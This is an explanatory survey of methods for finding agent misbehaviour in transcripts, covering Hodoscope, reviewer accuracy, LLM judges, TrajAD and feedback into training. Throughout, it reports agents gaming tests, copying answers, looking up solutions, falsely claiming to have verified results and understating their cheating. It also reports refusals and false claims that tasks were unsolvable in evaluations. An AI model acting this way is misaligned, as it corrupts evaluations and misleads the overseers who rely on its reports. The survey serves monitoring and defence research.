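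Comparing groups is the central idea of the method, but removing the comparison made the method much worse only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two testbeds, the program found the problem almost as fast by starting with whatever the group under review did most. Even on ImpossibleBench, the average position of 62 had a standard deviation of 72, so the position varied widely from one sample to the next.

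On SWE-bench the summaries mattered most. Without them, the first problem appeared at position 31, no better than random order. Choosing actions only for their variety, with no density weighting, was worse than random order on all three testbeds. Older models worked about as well as the newer ones when they replaced both the summariser and the embedding model. Using them makes the method cheaper to run than the default version, which cost only about $35 for some 11,900 actions.

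HDBSCAN is a standard clustering program that looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones and can estimate how strongly a new point belongs to an existing cluster. Zhong and colleagues fitted it to the comparison groups, then ranked the actions of the group under review from weakest membership to strongest. They didn't search for outliers within the group under review, because the `git log` commands formed a dense cluster there and would have looked normal.

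They also gave HDBSCAN an advantage by using the known answers to choose its minimum cluster size separately for each testbed. It still took longer than Hodoscope on all three, and on SWE-bench it did much worse than random order. A likely reason is that HDBSCAN gives a high rank to anything outside the other groups' clusters, even an unusual command that appears only once, whereas Hodoscope favours repeated behaviour.

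The measured positions are based on the assumption that a reader recognises misbehaviour on sight. An agent rewriting a test is easy to recognise, but a reader who reacted to `git log` as Claude did would miss it. That reader might see few other examples, because the first 20 actions contained an average of only 1.2 clear cases on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench. The map helps because a reader can look at the neighbours of any suspicious point.

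Zhong and colleagues also measured positions within a group they already knew contained the problem. A reader who didn't know which group to check would have to go through them all. The software can alternate between groups, listing the top action from each, then the second from each, and so on. With the 15 models on Commit0, a case at position 1 in its own group would then appear between positions 1 and 15. With the five groups on SWE-bench, a case at position 3 would appear between positions 11 and 15. Alternating would move cases down the list in the same way if each group were in random order, so the ranking would keep its relative advantage, but the amount of reading grows with the number of groups.

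### Harmless differences, rare acts and sequences

Most differences between models are probably harmless. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 345,667 transcripts from 21 public benchmarks and found that models have stable habits even after allowing for the task and the software around the model. When the groups are different models, some regions of the map will be red even if no model has cheated. Comparing one model under two conditions, as on ImpossibleBench, avoids these false leads, though the model can still have legitimate reasons to behave differently in each condition.

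Some red regions will also be due to chance. If we split one model's runs at random into two groups, their densities wouldn't match exactly. Zhong and colleagues present the density difference as a visual guide, not a statistical test. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) includes such a test. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from two models and proposes a difference in words, and the program then checks the proposal on answers to prompts it had set aside. Hodoscope's users could do something similar by finding a cluster in half the runs and counting how often the behaviour occurs in the other half.

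*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) also compares answers, using 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model lists the differences between two models' answers to each prompt. A program then clusters these differences and summarises each cluster as a claim that one model does something more than the other. Agents' runs are harder to pair this way, because two runs of the same task can diverge after a few actions and then have no matching steps.

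Rare actions are a more serious problem for Hodoscope. In a group of 940 actions, each one contributes only 1/940 of the density, so a single incident forms no cluster, however harmful it is. It might still appear on the list if it lies far from all the other actions, but so might many harmless ones.

The map also discards the order of actions, so it can miss a suspicious sequence whose steps may each look ordinary, such as reading a password file and then sending a message. *ATLAS* (2026) keeps the order. A language model creates categories for the actions and their results and merges those with similar meanings. The method then estimates the probability of moving from one category to the next, much as the policy graphs for game agents did.

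*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), which is about predicting failure and next steps, also models transcripts as moves between states. Its anomaly score combines several signs, including moves that the model doesn't allow, unusual final states and excessive loops. The AUROC was 0.747 on SWE-agent transcripts and 0.653 on SWE-smith transcripts. Of the ten highest-scoring runs in each dataset, all ten were correct detections for SWE-agent, but only two were for SWE-smith. The order of steps is clearly informative, but the detector isn't accurate enough to use without a person checking its results.

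### Finding categories without a second group

Hodoscope needs at least two groups to make a comparison, and someone has to choose them. With only one group, it can still rank actions by density, as in the version that took 62 actions to find the problem on ImpossibleBench.

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoTraceGT, a method that needs no comparison group. It automates grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers build categories from their material instead of starting with a list. A language model labels incidents in each transcript and attaches a quotation to every label. It groups the labels into categories, one batch of transcripts at a time, and merges these into a running list. It stops when two batches in a row add almost nothing new.

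On three benchmarks, the resulting categories covered 74% to 91% of the failure types that human experts had listed, according to GPT-5. They also included some that the experts had missed. In one, an agent announces a change of plan but never carries it out, a pattern that Hodoscope couldn't detect from single actions.

AutoTraceGT's stopping rule can make it miss rare behaviour. If an agent does something in 1% of runs and each batch contains 20 runs, there is a 67% chance that two batches in a row contain no example, so the program could stop before it reaches one. It also records whether each category comes from successful or failed runs, but this doesn't help detect reward hacking. On Commit0 before the fix, for example, a run that copied the answer would have counted as a success.

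Transluce, which develops the transcript-analysis tool Docent, uses an AI agent to look for new behaviours. A user asks the agent to find, for example, the main reasons why runs fail, and can then have a language-model judge measure how common each one is. This approach is flexible, but what the agent finds depends partly on what the user asks.

Researchers can also compare an agent with itself at different points in training. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest. They passed its transcripts through a second language model and used a sparse autoencoder to split that model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They looked for features that became more or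 less common during training, and had a language model group similar features into hypotheses. Separately, they summarised the transcripts in stages and asked a language model what had changed.

The agent earned a small reward for each message, and Yan and colleagues found from the features that it had started sending duplicates. When they looked further, they found that it had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Keyword counts confirmed both trends. A search limited to rewarded actions would have missed the diary entries.

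They also compared this run with one that had stopped improving. From the sixth batch of training onward, a feature linked to ending a phase of the game distinguished the two runs. Their rewards diverged three batches later. The feature might serve as an early warning, but they compared only one run of each kind, and any two training runs will differ in some feature.

It is less clear whether people can use such discoveries. Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated the hypotheses from the summaries as the most helpful. Yan and colleagues then asked 32 volunteers which of two short excerpts came from later in training. Seven of the 12 hypotheses based on grouped features improved the volunteers' accuracy, but only one of the six based on summaries did. The excerpts were too short to show much long-term strategy, which put the summary-based hypotheses at a disadvantage. Still, as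 with policy descriptions, the experts' ratings were a poor predictor of what would help someone with a task.

### When every group cheats

Comparing groups fails if they all misbehave equally. Suppose a forbidden behaviour has a density of 0.30 in one of 15 groups and zero in the rest. The difference between that group and the average of the others is then 0.30. If seven of the other 14 groups have the same density, the difference falls to 0.15, and if all of them do, it is zero. Shared misbehaviour could have reduced the difference on Commit0. According to *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, Claude Opus also copied code from the project history, and its actions were part of the average that Hodoscope subtracted.

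Models may share a bad habit because they had similar training, but agents that work together can also pick one up from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem from ImpossibleBench in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. The record usually marked each entry as accepted or rejected, depending on whether the code passed the tests.

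These figures come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna:

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with a teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had checked a teammate's cheat and almost always rejected it | 34% |

Some agents also cheated without having seen an example. In the first round of one team experiment, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code counted as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and without the sentence.

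Vaid didn't test Hodoscope, but we can work out how it would handle a team of 16 agents in which 15 cheat, with each agent treated as a group. If cheating has a density of 0.30 in each cheater's actions, the average over the 15 other agents is 0.28, a difference of only 0.02. The honest agent would stand out far more. Its distinctive actions might include reporting the faulty test, so a reader who looked into them could still discover the problem.

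A better comparison group would be agents that never had access to the shared record. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, so cheating would be clearly over-represented in the team. The comparison group could also be agents running another model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Hodoscope's summaries would be useful in either comparison. In the experiment where Vaid checked, every agent that cheated had written its own code, so a search for copied text would not have connected the cases, but summaries of the code's purpose might have.

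In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents posted no warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Part of that gap may be due to differences between problems, because all the agents in a network worked on the same problem and some problems may lead to more cheating than others.

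The cheating did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often whole teams of deployed agents adopt the same misconduct.

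## From a flag to a human verdict

In Hodoscope, a person decides whether a distinctive action is misbehaviour. The other detectors need the same last step before anyone acts on their output. Reviewers' time is limited, and when misbehaviour is rare they spend most of it on runs where nothing is wrong.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a company stores 100,000 trajectories and 100 of them contain misbehaviour. Its detector catches 80% of the bad ones at a false positive rate of 5%.

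| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad trajectories | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal trajectories | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,075 | 94,925 | 100,000 |

With $p$ for the share of bad trajectories, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot p}{\text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)} = \frac{80}{5{,}075} \approx 1.6\%$$

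Only one flag in 63 is right. The detector is still useful, because someone reading at random would find one bad trajectory in 1,000. But checking 5,075 flags would take one person about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year's work, even at 20 minutes each. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of errors in agents' runs, averaged 20 to 30 minutes per trajectory, depending on the benchmark.

Catching more of the bad trajectories would hardly improve precision. A detector that caught all 100 would raise it to only 2.0%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.5% would raise it to 14%. The company could also run a second detector on the flagged trajectories. If it flagged 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the normal ones, 314 flags would remain, and 64 of them, about one in five, would be correct. In practice the second detector would probably do worse, because the normal trajectories it receives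 are the ones the first detector wrongly flagged.

### Thresholds, ranked lists and review budgets

The usual way to set a threshold is to label a sample by hand and see how detections and false alarms change as the threshold moves. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, advise choosing a threshold according to how many misses and false alarms the user can tolerate. For example, if catching one bad trajectory is worth the time of 100 reviews, a flag is worth reviewing when it has at least a 1% chance of being right. The 5,075 flags meet this standard on average, but the lowest-scoring ones may not.

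With a fixed threshold, the workload depends on the size of the log, so twice as many trajectories bring about twice as many flags. The alternative is to fix the workload, rank the trajectories by score and read from the top until the time runs out. Suppose reviewers have time for 500:

| What they read | Trajectories read | Bad ones found |
|---|---|---|
| Every flag above the threshold | 5,075 | 80 |
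| 500 flags picked at random | 500 | 8 |
| The 500 highest scores | 500 | 40 |

The last row assumes that the detector catches 40% of the bad trajectories at a false positive rate of 0.46%. Another detector with the same AUROC could do much worse, because AUROC covers the whole ranking and the reviewers see only the top 0.5%. A fixed budget also doesn't adjust to the amount of misbehaviour. The reviewers would still read 500 trajectories in a month without any, and they would miss at least half of the bad ones in a month with 1,000.

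A short ranked list is enough to discover that some kind of misbehaviour exists, since one clear example will do. It is also quick to read if it consists of single actions. In the three Hodoscope tests, Zhong and colleagues calculate that the text before the first confirmed case was less than 5% as long as an average transcript. A threshold is better for catching every instance of a known misbehaviour.

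Someone also has to check the trajectories below the threshold, because 20 bad ones are among them. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling these, but a random sample of 500 would have only a 10% chance of containing any of the 20. Running the detector on known bad cases gives a better estimate of the miss rate, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour people already know about.

### What the reviewer sees

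A reviewer given only a score would have to read the whole run. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a system that provides more detail, described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Several language models read each transcript, along with a list of known kinds of cheating and information about the intended solution. Each model returns the categories that apply, a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. The system counts a case as a detection if the average confidence is at least 5.

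The message numbers let a person check the claim at its source. *Transect* (2026), a tool for long transcripts, also links its account of what the agent did to the original text. Dubois and colleagues recommend making the model cite passages because models' reports sometimes include content that isn't in the transcript. They add that reading about five turns before and after the flagged moment can help more than reading everything.

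The reviewer also needs to know what the agent was allowed to do. When CAISI examined its logs, it found that it had never told agents not to look up answers online for Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. An agent that looked up answers spoiled the measurement without breaking a stated rule. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that clearer rules in the prompts also reduced false positives from the reviewing models.

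A reviewer who sees the model's justification may accept a plausible but false accusation, just as readers of policy descriptions often accepted plausible inventions. Dubois and colleagues therefore prefer raters who haven't seen the detector's output. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion and deception between agents, had annotators first label the conversation alone and then judge the automatic scorer's findings. Working in two steps takes longer, so it suits a test sample better than thousands of flags.

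### How accurate the reviewers are

Studies of reviewers mostly measure how often two people agree. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students judged whether agents operating a computer had completed their tasks. *ATBench* (2026) compares three annotators' labels with carefully checked labels for 50 unsafe runs.

| Study | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Did the agent complete the task? | Two people agreed on 89–99% of runs |
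| *ATBench* | Where did the risk come from, and what harm could follow? | Annotators matched the checked labels in 80–88% of cases |
| *ATBench* | In what way did the agent fail? | Annotators matched the checked labels in 60–72% of cases |
| *Inter-Agent Influence* | Which of four mechanisms appear in the conversation? | Two people agreed on 68% of answers |

People evidently judge outcomes more reliably than they judge how an agent went wrong. The 68% is also weaker than it looks. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

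$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both people answered at random at their usual rates. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, kappa was 0.27, which means that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement. The two annotators agreed with each other less often than either agreed with the automatic scorer.

The *ATBench* comparison comes closest to measuring accuracy, but every run in it was unsafe, so it can't show how often people would wrongly judge a harmless run to be unsafe. That error matters most when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a reviewer correctly judges 95% of bad trajectories and 95% of normal ones. Of the 5,075 flagged trajectories, this reviewer would confirm 76 of the 80 bad ones and about 250 normal ones, so about three-quarters of the confirmed cases would be wrong. If a second reviewer with the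 same accuracy read only those 326 cases, they would confirm about 72 bad trajectories and 12 normal ones. The second review would remove most of the false confirmations for little extra reading, although the same ambiguous passage could mislead both reviewers.

### The transcript reviews by AISI and CAISI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed 6,390 transcripts in 2025 without starting from a particular detector. Nine models had each made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking puzzles, in which the agent must find a secret string. Staff first read failed attempts at ten of the puzzles and noted what looked odd, such as one model's frequent refusals. They then used programs to measure all the transcripts.

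About 30% of the transcripts from one model, which AISI calls B4, were around 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", typically entered through the tool for submitting answers. A keyword search confirmed the pattern. Transcript length is about the simplest anomaly score possible, yet it exposed a serious measurement problem. B4 hadn't attempted the task in nearly a third of its runs, so its pass rate didn't measure what it could do.

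AISI also had GPT-4.1 check messages for statements such as a request for more information. Checking one message at a time was more reliable than checking a whole transcript at once. Checking 90 long transcripts for one statement cost about £30, so checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost up to about £2,100 per statement. AISI only spot-checked these results and recommends proper statistical validation in future.

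CAISI searched its old logs for cheating. It began with deliberately "overzealous" reviewing models, which might flag any internet search, then had people remove the false positives and refine the criteria. Flagging too much at first makes sense because people can correct a false flag but never see a case the models missed. CAISI also kept the human labels to test later versions of the system.

The confirmed cases were rare. CAISI found three runs in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench puzzle by finding the answer online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. On 498 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, o3 looked up a newer version of the code in two cases (0.4%), and o4-mini passed the tests without a proper fix in five (1%). At these last two rates, most of an ordinary detector's flags would be false positives. People checked every successful case, but CAISI warns that the system may have missed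 others. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common.

In 2026 AISI combined a language-model monitor with manual review, as described in its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, and used cheating they had already found by hand to estimate how often it missed cases. They present the monitor's counts of cheating as lower bounds. Every model they tested tried to cheat in some runs. Asking the agent was a poor substitute for reviewing the log, because models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

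### From a verdict to a rule or a judge

Once reviewers confirm a pattern, they need to name it so that others can recognise and count it. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* offers a shared vocabulary, Act·ONOMY, with 10 broad actions (such as planning or evaluating), 46 subactions and 120 narrower categories. Its developers built it from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in 20 research papers. When two of them independently labelled 20 new sentences, their agreement (kappa) was 0.87 for the broad actions and 0.72 for the subactions. However, those sentences came from papers, which are tidier than raw transcripts.

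In one transcript, the labels revealed a pattern that a reviewer could easily miss. The agent concluded that its change had worked, noted that it ought to test it, recognised that it couldn't run the server, and submitted the change anyway. The developers then looked for the last two steps in 32 other runs and found them in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time, so the pattern is worth investigating but isn't yet an established warning sign.

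The simplest way to search for a known pattern is a fixed rule. A rule takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but it misses variants. Dubois and colleagues first searched for refusals by looking for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", and missed agents that refused in other words. They replaced the rule with a judge, a language model given written definitions of four degrees of refusal. On 400 labelled samples, the judge separated refusals from the rest with an F1 of 0.998. When they reviewed its results, they noticed agents that gave up by claiming the task was unsolvable, so they widened one of the definitions. Refusals are relatively easy to define, and a judge would probably score lower on subtler misbehaviour.

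Zhong and colleagues tested whether examples found with Hodoscope could improve judges. The original prompt already included an instruction to look for cheating and a statement that changing the tests was unacceptable. The researchers spent less than ten minutes picking six examples of cheating from Hodoscope's clusters, then added them to the prompt with comments. The judges then scored full runs from ImpossibleBench. The table gives averages over runs by three agents.

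| Judge | AUROC before | AUROC after | Caught at 5% false positives, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples helped the two weaker judges but harmed the strongest. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the stronger models could already detect these patterns, so the examples added little and may have narrowed their focus to particular tricks at the expense of broader reasoning. Zhong and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

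The last two columns matter more to a reviewer than the AUROC. At about 5,000 false flags, GPT-5.4-mini would catch 86 of 100 bad trajectories with the original prompt and only 58 with the examples. GPT-4o-mini would catch none either way, despite its better AUROC. It probably gave its highest score to more than 5% of the honest runs, so any threshold low enough to flag a run would exceed the 5% limit on false flags.

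CAISI, by contrast, found that its reviewing models worked best with concrete examples. Its prompts also included examples of behaviour to ignore, whereas all six of Hodoscope's examples showed cheating. That might explain the different results, but CAISI gives no figures comparing prompts with and without examples. It is worth testing a judge again on labelled cases after adding examples to its prompt.

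### A detector trained on known faults

With enough labelled cases, developers can train a detector instead of writing instructions for one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, did this in February 2026 for three categories of fault:

- Task failure: the agent reasons wrongly or carries out a wrong action, and doesn't complete the task.
- Process inefficiency: it completes the task but takes unnecessary steps, such as going round in a loop.
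- Unwarranted continuation: it carries on when the task is impossible or already finished.

Real faults with exact labels are scarce, so they made their own. They started with 34,436 sound runs covering mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated physical tasks. In each, they changed a step, for example by inserting a wrong tool call, and had a language model write a continuation consistent with the error. Because they chose the step, they knew where the fault was without labelling it. This produced 31,742 faulty runs, which they paired with the originals to make 63,484 examples. People who checked 500 of them agreed with the fault's category in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%.

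Liu and colleagues then trained the small model Qwen3-4B to read a run, decide whether it is faulty and name the first faulty step. A location counts as correct only if the model gives the right step number and its description of the error roughly matches the real one. They added the second condition because models could score about 71.5% on step numbers largely by guessing.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Fault located |
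|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajAD | 82.9% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B without this training | 79.1% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 76.2% | 69.6% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B without this training | 68.6% | 64.7% | 64.2% | 9.1% |

Training clearly helped, most of all with locating the fault. But the models compared with TrajAD were all small, so the results don't show how well a leading model would do with a good prompt. The precision also depends on half the test runs being faulty. The figures imply a false positive rate of about 17%. Among the company's 100,000 trajectories, TrajAD would catch about 82 of the 100 bad ones and flag about 17,000 normal ones, so fewer than one flag in 200 would be right. It gives a verdict instead of a score, so users can't raise a threshold unless they extract the probability behind the verdict.

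Naming the faulty step could save reviewing time. Failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of search agents, contain 73 messages on average. A reviewer who reads the named message and five on either side reads 11 of them, or 15%. If the location is right 54% of the time and the reviewer otherwise reads the whole run, the reviewer reads about 40 messages on average, a saving of almost half. A false flag has no faulty step to find, so naming a step saves time only if the reviewer is willing to dismiss the flag after 11 messages. When misbehaviour is rare, nearly all flags are false, so most of the possible saving comes from dismissing them early, which also risks missing a fault elsewhere in the run.

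*SearchAuditor* uses error location more cautiously. Claude Opus 4.6 suggests regions that may contain the error, and a person checks each one and can move the critical step to an earlier decision or reject the suggestion. Liu and colleagues intend to use location to stop an agent while it works, return it to the state before the fault and let it try again. Their experiments measure how well faults are detected and located, but not how much retrying helps.

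Unlike an outlier detector, TrajAD learns from examples of faults. It can therefore recognise its three kinds of fault even when they are common in the log, but it is not trained to detect other kinds, which an outlier detector might flag. For example, a coding agent that copies the answer from `git log` finishes its task quickly and stops, so its behaviour fits none of the three kinds.

Liu and colleagues tested TrajAD on unfamiliar tasks. A version trained without the simulated physical tasks had an F1 of 83.1% on them, compared with 83.8% for a version trained with them. Its location score was much lower, at 38.3% compared with 52.5%. Both versions had seen the same three kinds of fault, so the test shows that the method transfers to new tasks but not whether it transfers to new faults. A language model also wrote the text after many of the inserted faults, so TrajAD could have learned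 to detect a change of writing style rather than the faults themselves.

### Returning faults to training

Developers can also use confirmed faults to change the agent itself. *AgentOmnia*, a training framework that Huawei Cloud published in July 2026, compares successful and failed runs during reinforcement learning. On some tasks, up to 10% of tool calls were malformed, for example because they named a tool that didn't exist, and over 70% of these malformed calls occurred in failed runs. This led the developers to add a reward for valid calls.

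In a separate check, a language model examines suspicious high-reward runs and classifies the cause as reward hacking, a mistake by the judge, a fault in the environment or overly lenient criteria. In one run, the agent invented prices for groceries that weren't on the list and falsely claimed to have verified the total. The remedy depends on the cause, because penalising the agent for a fault in the environment or the judge would teach it the wrong lesson.

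A language model diagnoses each failure that remains after training, groups similar failures and writes a specification for new practice tasks. For example, if an agent books a hotel in the departure city instead of near the arrival airport, the new tasks require it to pass information correctly through at least three tools. The developers tried one round of this process and report modest gains. The full training programme raised the pass rate on their own benchmark from 9% to 37%, but most of the gain came from the original training data, so it isn't evidence that this process works.

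In this loop, language models make most of the diagnoses, and a wrong one can affect every later run. A program can check whether a tool exists, so a reward for valid calls leaves little room for error or evasion. A judge's opinion is easier to exploit, because agents trained against a judge can learn to make their cheating look legitimate. If people reviewed a sample of the diagnoses, they would catch some errors before they reach training, and this would take far less time than reading every run.
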